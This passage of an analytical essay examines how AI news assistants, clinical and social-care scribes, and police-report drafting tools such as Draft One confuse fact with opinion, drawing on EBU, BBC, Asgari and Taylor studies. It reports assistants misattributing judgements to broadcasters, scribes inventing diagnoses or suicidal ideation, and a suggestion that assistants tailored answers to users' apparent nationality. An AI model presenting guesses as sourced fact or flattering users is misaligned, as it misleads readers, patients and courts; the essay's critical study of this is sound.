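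The 6% also depends on where the journalists set the threshold for a significant problem. They found significant problems in separating opinion from fact in 176 answers and "some issues" in another 474, which together make up 24% of all answers. The equivalent figure for editorialisation is 20%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, often because it gave no links, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants combined.

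Some related errors also fall outside the two categories. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors from the study into 38 types, only three of which are for opinion and editorialisation. It lists unsupported causal links under accuracy, as when Copilot implied that Elon Musk had resigned as a presidential adviser because of the row over his alleged Nazi salute. It treats leaving out one side of a radio debate as an error of context. It puts ChatGPT's remark that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics" under over-confident tone, although the remark is plainly a judgement. The 6% therefore probably understates fact-opinion confusion in the broad sense.

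### Four answers and what went wrong in them

When Czech Radio asked Copilot "What does NATO do?", the chatbot replied that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This praise came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot didn't name him. A link to the interview doesn't solve the problem, because the reader has to open it to learn that a politician was speaking.

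When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot said that the United States was "imposing tariffs equivalent to those applied by its trading partners", without attributing the claim to the White House. The claim is factual rather than an opinion in Pew's sense, because economists can check it, and Radio-Canada's journalist noted that several had refuted it. The EBU's category thus includes disputed factual claims made by an interested party. That is reasonable for news, where readers need to know who is speaking in both cases, but it makes the category overlap with accuracy, since Copilot's sentence was also false if the economists were right.

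The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Gemini answered that "critics, including SVT and other news sources", argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. Gemini did attribute the opinion this time, but it wrongly counted SVT among the critics, when SVT had only reported the criticism. It closed by saying that many commentators, "including SVT, point out" that Orbán was gradually dismantling liberal democracy. "Point out", like "know", implies that the claim is true, so Gemini endorsed the opinion as well as misattributing it to SVT.

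Other broadcasters found the same error. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with the view that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited Belgium's VRT with saying that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia, but the financial economist Tom Simonts had said it.

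In the fourth case, nobody in the cited source had expressed the judgement. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump "often used simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs, and cited RTBF, which had used neither adjective. Many economists might think the adjectives fair, but the citation made ChatGPT's own evaluation look like RTBF's.

Editorialisation is sometimes harder to identify. Gemini's answer to a question from the German broadcaster ARD included the statements that it was "crucial" to limit global warming and that slowing climate change required cutting emissions rapidly to zero. The EBU treats both as editorialised. The first is a value judgement, but the second is mostly a claim about what would work, which climate scientists can test. A better objection to the second is that the answer credited it to ARD's news site without linking to an article, so nobody could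 check whether the site had said it.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The journalists judged how assistants handled their own employers' work. They knew that work well, which helps in checking, for example, whether RTBF ever wrote "simplistic". But their employers had an interest in the result. The EBU uses the findings to argue for more control over how AI companies use news, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have been strict with all of them.

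Project teams rechecked every significant issue that the journalists reported. As described, these checks would have removed false alarms more readily than they found opinions that a journalist had missed. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed on the same answer. This is a serious gap because trained annotators in other studies often disagreed about borderline cases. The report also has no comparison with news written by people. The EBU accepts that news organisations occasionally make these types of error, and the BBC opening sentences that Maynez and colleagues examined show why counting them would be useful.

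The request for the broadcaster's own sources probably affected the editorialisation figures most. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linked to someone else or to nothing. Journalists found such unsupported sourcing claims in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant, and the EBU suspects that the wording of the prompt encouraged them. A judgement after "according to ARD" looks like ARD's own, so these claims may explain much of Gemini's 11% editorialisation figure. People who ask about the news seldom request a particular broadcaster's sources, so they may see fewer opinions credited to one.

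The measure for opinion and fact is less exposed to this problem because it covers every answer. Of the 176 significant failures, 107 involved content cited from the broadcaster and 69 did not.

Differences between broadcasters are harder to explain. Each set contained only about 120 answers, so 1% is roughly one answer and 17% is roughly 20. If every set had the same underlying rate, chance alone would have produced results from about 2% to 11%. A result of 17% therefore needs another explanation, such as weaker AI performance in the broadcaster's language, different sources or stricter journalists. The EBU lists these explanations and warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

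The study also can't show how often assistants make errors when summarising a text that the user supplies, because these assistants had to search the web, choose pages and combine them, and could go wrong at each step. Copilot could have made the Vondra error even if it had been given only one interview to summarise. But when Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's error began with its choice of source. It relied on a satirical radio segment and presented the jokes as evidence. Journalists reported that checking one answer could take several hours, partly because the linked pages often didn't contain the claims they were meant to support.

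The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) overstates what the study measured. Its full headline says assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time", but that figure includes answers whose only significant fault was a lack of links, which doesn't misrepresent anyone's reporting. More narrowly, the EBU report found that 15% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including altered quotations.

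The evidence on sycophancy is weaker still. Radio-Canada and Belgium's VRT both asked, "Is Trump starting a trade war?" ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to VRT named the European Union. The EBU toolkit suggests that the assistants fitted their answers to the user's apparent nationality. That may be so, but the two tests also differed in assistant, language and requested sources. The toolkit says its examples are only suggestive, because the study did not set out to test leading questions.

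### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC published an earlier, smaller version of the study in February 2025. According to Press Gazette, the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions in December 2024 and had its journalists with expertise in each topic review the answers. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the errors included "the conflation of opinion and fact".

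Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports an example in which ChatGPT and Copilot cited the BBC and described the proposed restrictions in a UK bill to allow assisted dying as "strict". The word came from Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had introduced the bill. The BBC had also quoted opponents. The assistants left out both the attribution to Leadbeater and the opponents' views, and each omission made the other harder to notice. If they had included an opponent's view, "strict" would at least have looked disputed.

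The BBC took part again in 2025, so the EBU report can compare its two sets of answers:

| Significant issues in BBC answers | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% of answers (about 43) to 3% (about seven). That drop is too large to put down to chance, and it was proportionally larger than for the other problems in the table. Editorialisation fell too, and answers seemed to contain fewer opinionated conclusions, though the EBU calls that observation anecdotal.

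The improvement doesn't show that the models learned to handle opinions better, because the questions changed between rounds. A set with fewer disputed subjects would give assistants fewer opinions to mishandle. The BBC also had to choose the second set further in advance, which made fast-moving stories less likely. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, so any improvement in its answers came from product updates or the different questions. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which was likely to make the results worse.

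### Tests since the EBU study

The Polish press research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a smaller replication in January 2026, putting 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports at least one significant problem in 46% of answers, almost exactly the EBU's figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Markowska's table lists Gemini as giving no sources, yet only 57% of its answers count as having a significant problem. Under the EBU's rules, all of Gemini's answers would have counted.

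The company also classed 12% of answers as biased, with rates from 8% for Perplexity to 15% for Gemini. That category is the closest to editorialisation, but Markowska doesn't define it, so the 12% can't be compared with the EBU's earlier 6% to tell whether the problem had grown. She also doesn't say which versions of the assistants the company tested.

Every day in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five most important news events, with a three-sentence summary and a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of 839 links led to an article, and that 142 of those articles matched what the chatbot had said about them. In one summary, ChatGPT claimed that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article mentioned no debate and Roy knew of none.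 Grok claimed that a mother had abandoned her daughter by a highway "in order to go on vacation", a motive that no outlet had reported. One person judged all the results, so the examples are more useful than the totals.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still reporting the October figures, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. The October figures are for free products from mid-2025, such as ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, so they can't be taken as error rates for the assistants people use now.

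## Clinical and social care notes drafted from recorded conversations

Readers can rarely check a medical note or care record against another source, as they usually can with a chatbot's answer about the news. The original conversation was private, and the note may be the only account of it that anyone looks at again. AI scribes draft these notes in several steps, and each step can present what someone reported as fact, or turn a fact into a judgement.

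### From recording to signature

Suppose Dana sees her doctor about her sleep. She says she gets about four hours a night and that her sister thinks she has stopped trying. The doctor asks, "Feeling low?" and Dana answers, "Up and down." He notices she has lost weight since her last visit but doesn't mention it. At the end he says, "Let's do some blood tests, just to rule things out."

| Step | In the room | In the record |
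|---|---|---|
| Recording | Dana has visibly lost weight | Nothing, because nobody mentioned it |
| Transcript | The doctor asks, "Feeling low?" | Dana: "Feeling low." |
| Draft | Dana says that her sister thinks she has stopped trying | Patient has stopped trying |
| Template | The doctor orders blood tests "to rule things out" | Assessment: low mood caused by poor sleep |
| Edit for a more formal tone | Dana says, "Up and down" | Patient describes unstable mood |
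| Signature | Nobody says what is wrong with Dana | The doctor's signed opinion is that poor sleep is causing her low mood |

An audio recording doesn't capture how a client looks. Katri Ylönen, who teaches social services in Finland, raised this problem in a newspaper opinion piece, according to Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*. She argues that a worker reacts differently to a client who is visibly unwell and anxious, and that a colleague who reads a record without those observations may not realise how serious the situation is. The worker could describe what she sees aloud so that the AI scribe picks it up, but telling a client "You look thin and anxious" would probably change the conversation.

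The transcript can also contain words that nobody said. Fortune (2024) reports that researchers found invented text in the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. When one speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", Whisper added "um, which were Black". The invented "um" makes the addition look like ordinary speech. The researchers judged nearly 40% of such inventions harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker. Parker (2025) notes in *Transcribing trust* that newer models recognise speech far more accurately. The remaining errors are still hard to catch later, because a note that repeats an error from the transcript will match the transcript when the two are compared.

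A scribe can also record a remark correctly but attribute it to the wrong speaker. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes one note that attributed a doctor's comment about a drug's side effect to the patient, and another that attributed a doctor's remark about dosage to a parent. Doctors ask a lot of leading questions, so this error can easily turn a doctor's suspicion into a patient's complaint, as with "Feeling low" in the table.

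When a doctor signs a drafted note, a model's guess such as "low mood caused by poor sleep" becomes a medical opinion without any change in wording. The next doctor who reads it has no reason to treat it as a guess.

### What a heading asks for

Many doctors arrange their notes under four headings, known as SOAP: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the doctor measures or finds on examination), Assessment (what the doctor concludes) and Plan (what happens next).

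The headings in a clinical note often show whose view a statement represents. A doctor who reads "low mood" under "Subjective" understands that the patient said so, even without the words "patient reports", but would read it under "Assessment" as the conclusion of the doctor who saw the patient. An AI scribe can therefore turn a report into a judgement just by putting it in the wrong field, and a reviewer who checks only whether the phrase occurs in the transcript will miss the error.

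A heading also tends to prompt a model to fill a gap with what usually goes there, which under "Assessment" is a diagnosis. Dana's doctor never gave one. He may suspect an overactive thyroid because of her weight, or depression, or nothing in particular, and the recording would be the same in each case. A better model could make a better guess, but it could not recover his reasoning from the audio, because he never stated it. Ylönen makes a related point about social care, where workers form many of their interpretations only after the meeting. A draft may therefore contain a judgement that the worker has not yet formed.

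Nobody asked Dana about suicide, so the only accurate entry under "Risk" is "not discussed". "No suicidal thoughts" looks like her answer to a question the doctor never asked, and it may lead the next doctor not to ask. Someone would be more likely to query the opposite error, "suicidal thoughts", because it is more alarming.

Social workers face the same problem with their own forms. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that the tools English councils are trying out summarise assessments into standardised templates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* also describes tools that produce documents already formatted for existing public-sector systems. This saves retyping, but councils designed those forms for social workers to fill in, and some of the boxes are for the social worker's professional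 view.

A template can require attribution as well as content. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides the best example, from its tests of a series of prompts for medical notes. One of the two best prompts told GPT-4 to give the main problem "as described by the physician" and to name the source of any history that didn't come from the patient. It also required a status for each item on the problem list, such as suspected, confirmed or unknown. With that template, Dana's note could say "Assessment: not mentioned" and attribute the opinion to her sister.

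The same prompt also included the instruction "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". If nobody mentioned allergies, the model can't follow this instruction without breaking the one to add nothing. Writing "No known allergies", for example, would add a claim that nobody made in the conversation.

Asgari and colleagues compared this prompt with an earlier one on the same 25 consultations. Major hallucinations, meaning those that could affect diagnosis or treatment, fell from four to one, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The drop in omissions is more convincing than the drop in hallucinations, which could be chance. The prompts also differed in several ways. For example, the earlier one told the model not to supply causes for medical conditions unless the doctor had specified them, and the new one left out this instruction.

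Two other changes made things worse. A new template-driven method produced more major hallucinations than the successful prompt. Asking the model to extract a list of facts first, then write the note from the list, raised major hallucinations from four to 25 and minor ones from five to 29. Asgari and colleagues don't explain why the list, which might have been expected to help, had the opposite effect. Perhaps it left out who stated each fact and what question they were answering, so the model had to guess both when writing the note.

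Major hallucinations were most common in the Plan section (21%), followed by Assessment (10.5%). This is consistent with the idea that fields requiring a decision lead to more unsupported content, but doesn't prove it, because no two prompts differed only in whether they included an Assessment heading.

### What the rules on records require

Record-keeping rules are written as if the person who records a judgement is also the person who made it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations that a record of an opinion should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. This guidance covers both hospitals and councils. Social Work England, which regulates the profession, requires social workers to keep accurate records and document how they reach decisions.

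A scribe's draft can break these rules without containing a false statement. Suppose the doctor did think that poor sleep was causing Dana's low mood. The note is right about his opinion, but the model that wrote it had no access to that opinion. If he didn't think so and missed the line when he checked the draft, the same note attributes to him an opinion he never held.

The duty to document how a decision was made is even harder to meet. When a model writes "Given the missed appointments, the worker considers the risk of disengagement to be moderate", it supplies both the reasoning and the conclusion. The social worker may agree with every word, but the sentence describes a process that didn't happen. She can correct this by writing the reasoning herself, though that is part of the work the scribe was supposed to save her.

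### Counting errors in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues carried out what they describe as the largest manual evaluation of notes written by language models. They ran 18 experiments, each using 25 mock GP consultations, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total. Fifty doctors checked the notes against the transcripts, two to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%, and 44% of those were major. The rate per note is higher, with an average of about two sentences with hallucinations in every five notes.

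The four types of hallucination were fabrication (43%), negation (30%), contextual (17%) and causality (10%). A negation error denies something clinically relevant, and a contextual error mixes in an unrelated topic. Causality covers cases where the model "speculates the cause of a given condition" without explicit support, so "low mood caused by poor sleep" would belong there. The study is unusual in separating one kind of inference from invention, but the category covers only inferences about causes. If the model had written "depression" after hearing about Dana's sleep, that inference would count as fabrication. A judgement such as "evasive" has no category of its own.

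The 1.47% is an average across prompts that worked well and prompts that worked badly, so it isn't the error rate of any product. The model-written notes all came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Clinicians wrote the notes in one of the 18 experiments, so the average may include some notes that no model wrote. The researchers started from transcripts, so they didn't test speech recognition. They all worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe.

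They also claim error rates below those of human note-takers. They compare an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per human-written note, with their own best prompts, which produced one or two major hallucinations and up to ten major omissions across 25 notes. This comparison counts all human errors but only the model's major ones. With minor omissions included, the prompt with ten major omissions left out 84 items, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the human figure of four.

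Their own comparison of the model's notes with notes clinicians wrote from consultation transcripts is more useful. The clinicians' notes contained fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations. The clinicians hadn't been in the consultations, so anything they added was also a guess. People evidently fill gaps in medical notes much as the BBC's journalists did in their opening sentences.

Taylor and colleagues studied a scribe in real use. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try one and produced 7,545 notes with it. They rated 356 of these for four kinds of error:

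| Type of error | How the doctors' questionnaire defines it | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | The draft lacks something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Inaccurate use of something from the visit, including crediting it to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or protected groups | 1.1% |

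About a third of the notes had at least one of these problems, and 5.3% had one that the doctor considered a serious risk if left uncorrected. The true share of notes with errors may be higher, because the 11.5% apparently leaves out inventions that seemed harmless. Doctors rated severity from 0 to 5, and the results treat 0 as "no concerns", but the published examples of level 0 errors include advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave.

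The definitions matter even more for inferences. A hallucination here has to be inaccurate, so a correct guess doesn't count as one. The doctors also rated their own visits without a transcript, typically about four hours later. If the scribe had written "low mood caused by poor sleep" and Dana's doctor agreed, he would probably have accepted it, perhaps without remembering that he never said it. Testing whether the note is true makes sense for patient safety, because a note should contain what the doctor thinks, but Asgari and colleagues tested whether the source supports it.

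Applied to Dana's visit, the two schemes come apart:

| Unsupported statement in the note | Asgari and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood caused by poor sleep | Causality | Hallucination only if the doctor disagrees |
| Depression | Fabrication | Hallucination only if the doctor disagrees |
| Patient was evasive | No clear type | No clear type, unless it counts as bias |
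| Patient feels she has stopped trying | No clear type | Accidental inclusion |
| Patient takes sleeping tablets | Fabrication | Hallucination if false |

Neither scheme has a category for an added judgement. The low figure for bias doesn't make up for this, because a doctor who reads one note can't see a slant that appears only across many notes, like the one Rickman found by changing the gender in care notes.

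Some of the examples in the California study could be either inferences or inventions. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included a history of osteoporosis "without supporting evidence". A model might infer diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar, the danger Ferracane and colleagues warned about, or produce it with no basis in the conversation. One of the errors at the highest level of severity was a misinterpretation, in which the note linked the wrong diagnosis to a history that the patient had given.

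In the 960 notes for which the changes are known, doctors typically altered 9% of the words, though averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 15% of the notes exactly as the scribe had drafted them. These figures are a poor measure of how many errors got through, because a good draft needs little editing and a serious error can come from a single word, such as a missing or added "no" that reverses a finding.

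This reportedly happened to a patient in England. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog. In one, a scan summary said "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. The tool lost a negation rather than adding an inference or opinion, and the same thing happened to many of the plain negatives that Du and colleagues traced through hospital notes.

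According to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), Ontario's Auditor General found that the province had evaluated its AI scribes inadequately, and that inaccuracies and hallucinations had occurred in testing and in some actual use. A government official disputes how serious these problems are. The OECD's entry describes the errors only as inaccuracies and hallucinations, which could include both a reasonable guess about a diagnosis and an invented prescription.

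*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Studies count and define hallucinations so differently that a hospital can't use this range to estimate how often a scribe presents a guess as a finding. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

### What social workers have seen

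The best-known evidence from social care is *Scribe and Prejudice?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published in February 2026. It is based on interviews from spring to autumn 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice service for adult social care. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) says the interviewees were 39 social workers, including senior staff. But Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said that the 39 interviews also included some with council managers and technical experts, though most were with social workers. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar published by the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS.

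In the most serious case, according to a social worker quoted by BASW, a tool's summary "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had "at no point" talked about it. She checked the draft and removed the statement before it reached the council's system.

Bruff calls the entry a fabrication, and he may be right, but nobody can tell without the transcript. The client might have said something like "I can't see the point of any of this", from which the model drew an inference it should not have stated as fact. The form might have had a field for risk, which the model filled in. Or the model might have made up the entry with nothing in the conversation or the form to prompt it. The social worker's statement that the client never talked about suicide is compatible with all three explanations.

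If the model reacted to a real remark, the social worker should delete the entry and ask the client what she meant. If the model invented the entry, the social worker has nothing to follow up, but the council should worry about the tool. A sentence such as "Client said she can't see the point; risk not discussed" would have let the next reader decide what to do.

Another social worker asked a tool to redraft a document in a different tone, and it added words that nobody had said. Checking the first draft would not have caught this error, because it was introduced during editing. Tone depends partly on content, so a request to change the tone can lead a tool to add new claims. For example, it might make "Dana missed two appointments" warmer by writing "Dana has found it hard to attend but values the support". If Dana never said that she valued the support, the record now attributes to her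 an opinion she may not hold. A client may be less likely to complain about that than about being called "evasive", but it could still count against her if she later says that the service didn't help.

Interviewees also described problems with what the tools included and how they worded it. One document included details about the weather or somebody's pets when the conversation had been about parents whose arguments were distressing their child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children in her care "horrific", and spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes such language to the text that models learn from, which doesn't follow the profession's standards for writing about people. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's conclusion that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records.

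These interviews show that such errors happen, but not how often, because the researchers asked people what they remembered and didn't compare records with recordings. People are more likely to remember an unfounded reference to suicide than a missing "she said", so the less dramatic errors are probably under-represented. Nobody in the study said they had missed errors in their own records, but some worried about errors in their colleagues' records, so some people are probably wrong about one or the other.

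Councils could measure the frequency themselves, since many of them have the drafts and the final records. Most don't, according to Bruff, because they bought the tools to save time and evaluate them by how much they save. He adds that some well-resourced councils have looked at quality in depth, and that others would like to but can't afford it.

### What users gain

Most users appear to save time, though the amount varies widely. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. A few saved nothing because they checked every line. Others read the draft in two minutes and pasted it into the system. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers are enthusiastic about the tools, while the institute describes current approaches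 to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, gave a more positive account at the CELCIS webinar. Before the council adopted a tool called Magic Notes, its children's services staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spent about a third of their time on administration. In a trial, an adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on average. Staff felt less stressed and more present in conversations, and Morgan believes the records have become more detailed, which matters to adults who later ask to read about their childhoods. About 300 of the 1,100 staff the council trained use the tool regularly. The council plans to repeat its survey of working time after a full year, so for now most of the evidence comes from staff reports and the trial.

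Recording a visit can help keep fact and opinion separate. A social worker who writes up a visit from memory in the evening also leaves out attributions and mixes up what she saw with what she concluded. A recording is a better source for the notes than her memory. If the council keeps the transcript, a colleague can also check who said what, which was never possible with handwritten notes.

Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, and says the council doesn't ask it to analyse anything. That comparison fits the transcript, but he also says the tool produces the agreed actions from an hour of supervision, which means it has to separate decisions from passing suggestions. That is closer to taking minutes, which everyone would want to read before they went on file. In practice the council does treat the drafts that way, since Morgan says staff must edit every note and take ownership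 of it.

The people described in the records seem to accept the tools on similar terms. Jed Meers told the same webinar about an experiment in which carers in England read one of three versions of a needs assessment. In one, a social worker took notes by hand. The other two used an AI tool, and only one of them mentioned a social worker checking the summary. Ratings fell sharply when the check wasn't mentioned. When it was, the carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. They were judging a written scenario and could not know how thorough the check would be.

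Care records may also be used in court, which the people who write them may not expect. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is already "impacting the integrity of written documents" and poses significant risks for family courts. Bruff asks how much weight a court should give to such a record compared with one that a person wrote. The answer depends on which parts the social worker can vouch for. If the record says that a mother "was evasive about the bruise", a lawyer can ask the social worker what the mother said and why it seemed evasive. A social worker who did not choose that word, but signed a draft containing it six months earlier, may have only the draft to rely on when answering.

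## Police reports and witness statements

A police report is often the first written account of an incident, and a prosecutor may read little else before deciding whether to charge someone. Suppose an officer stops a driver and shoots him. The officer could write "He moved his hand," which describes something a camera could show. "He reached for his waistband" can describe the same movement, but it implies that the driver was going for a gun. US courts ask whether a reasonable officer in that position would have thought the force was necessary, so the reference to the waistband could supply most of the justification for the shooting.

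### Why one verb matters so much

Police rules on force often depend on the same kind of description. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection policy lets agents use pepper spray on someone who offers "active resistance" but not on someone who is merely uncooperative. Active resistance means physical effort that appears intended to thwart the agent's control. Using a baton requires "assaultive resistance", which can include an apparent intent to make physical contact. A man who jerks his arm away might be flinching or resisting, and which rule applies depends on how the report describes the movement.

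Because these rules depend on what a person appeared to intend, an officer can't leave inferences out of the report. The officer can record both the observation and the conclusion by writing, "He moved his right hand towards his belt, and I thought he was reaching for a gun." A language model can produce the same sentence, although it didn't see the movement or think the man was reaching for a gun.

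The report may also replace the officer's own memory of the event. An officer who testifies a year later will probably reread it first, and may no longer be able to separate what he saw from what he read in the report. English civil courts already guard against this with other witnesses. The law firm Dechert notes that the rules for trial witness statements in the business courts require lawyers to avoid, as far as possible, any practice that might alter a witness's recollection.

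Other people's evidence can also depend on the report. In the Illinois case, a government witness named Parra gave a sworn declaration about CBP's conduct during an operation in Chicago. He had been in the field with CBP agents four or five times, and he based much of the declaration on their use-of-force reports.

### How Draft One writes a narrative

The best-known AI tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, made by Axon, the US company behind the Taser. Like the AI scribes used in clinics, it starts from a recording. Axon says it analyses the transcript of a body camera's audio and summarises all the dialogue as a police narrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes the model as a variant of ChatGPT and notes that it doesn't process the video. The officer then edits the draft and signs to confirm that it is accurate.

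Each draft contains blanks in square brackets for the officer to deal with, which are meant to add what the recording lacks and ensure that someone reads the text. A sample in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) describes a traffic stop that ends with the driver thanking the officer and both of them leaving "without further incident". The next blank is for any further actions after the warning, so the draft states that nothing else happened before the officer has filled in that information.

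Sources differ on what officers must do with the placeholders. Axon's question-and-answer page says officers must fill them in before they can copy or submit the text. Police Magazine's report on the product's launch says officers can either add information or remove the placeholder, and EFF says they can delete placeholders quickly. An officer who deletes a placeholder has seen that line but may not have read the paragraph around it.

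Blanks also mark missing information, not doubtful statements. A sentence such as "The driver became agitated" is unlikely to have a blank because nothing looks missing. The wording of a blank could even introduce a judgement. For example, "[INSERT why the driver seemed nervous]" would assume that the driver seemed nervous, while "[INSERT what the driver did with his hands]" is an open question.

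Axon also restricts Draft One to minor incidents and charges by default. That makes sense, since a wrong word in a report about a stolen bicycle usually does less harm than one in a report about a shooting. But each police agency controls the setting and can allow the tool for more serious cases. According to the company's product card, agencies can also switch to third-person reports. The sample draft is in the first person, so the model writes "me" for an officer whose view of the event it never had, and changing "I saw" to "Officer Lee saw" would not fix that problem.

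### What the recording can't show

Draft One can learn about a physical movement only if somebody mentions it or it makes an identifiable sound. The person most likely to mention it during a stop is the officer, who is giving orders and may already have drawn a conclusion. These examples are invented:

| Heard on the recording | What a draft could say | What the audio can't settle |
|---|---|---|
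| Officer: "Stop reaching!" | The driver reached for his waistband | Where his hand was and whether it moved |
| Officer: "Stop resisting!" | The driver resisted arrest | Whether he was pulling away or had lost his balance |
| Officer: "Why are you so nervous?" | The driver appeared nervous | How he looked or behaved |

All three drafts present something the officer said as something that happened. According to Police Magazine, Axon calibrated the model to prevent speculation and embellishment and to keep strictly to the transcript. That could reduce what the model adds, but it doesn't fix these sentences, because their content is already in the transcript. "Officer Lee told the driver to stop reaching" would be faithful to the recording, and a lawyer could compare it with the video.

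The transcript is likely to be least accurate when the details matter most. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), a study of body-camera footage, found that transcription became less accurate in chaotic, high-stakes scenes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that transcription errors, including invented words, may compound the language model's own errors. The City of Boulder, Colorado, tells residents that Draft One's drafts can contain mistakes and that their quality often depends on the quality of the audio.

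Video could settle some of these questions, but tools that analyse it can make new mistakes. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems on 27 public recordings from UK police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with their times, and transcribe what each person said. The system that did best overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the footage didn't support 13.6% of the events it listed. In a police report, a speaker error could present an officer's guess about what happened as a suspect's statement.

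These are not error rates for Draft One, which does a different job. Most of the recordings came from news outlets, which tend to publish severe or controversial incidents. Two other AI models drafted the reference list of events, and the human annotators who corrected it may have kept some of those models' interpretations. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge this risk, especially for force and restraint, the events whose descriptions are most likely to contain a judgement.

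### Time, completeness and what prosecutors think

As in social care, a recording can supply details that someone writing from memory would leave out, such as a driver's refusal to consent to a search. Axon's product page says officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, and that Draft One makes reports clearer, more concise and more consistent. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs (2025)*, which presents a similar research system, repeats the 40% figure and argues that standardising the key elements would make reports more transparent and fair. Standardisation would help if it required every report to include certain facts, such as whether the officer gave a warning. Standard wording is less useful, because a stock phrase such as "without further incident" sounds equally certain whether or not anybody checked.

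Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial that did not support the claim that AI drafting saves officers time. A tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio did not change how long officers took to complete them. Checking and correcting a draft may take as long as writing one, though the trial doesn't establish the reason. The result also doesn't rule out better reports, since officers could produce a more complete account in the same time.

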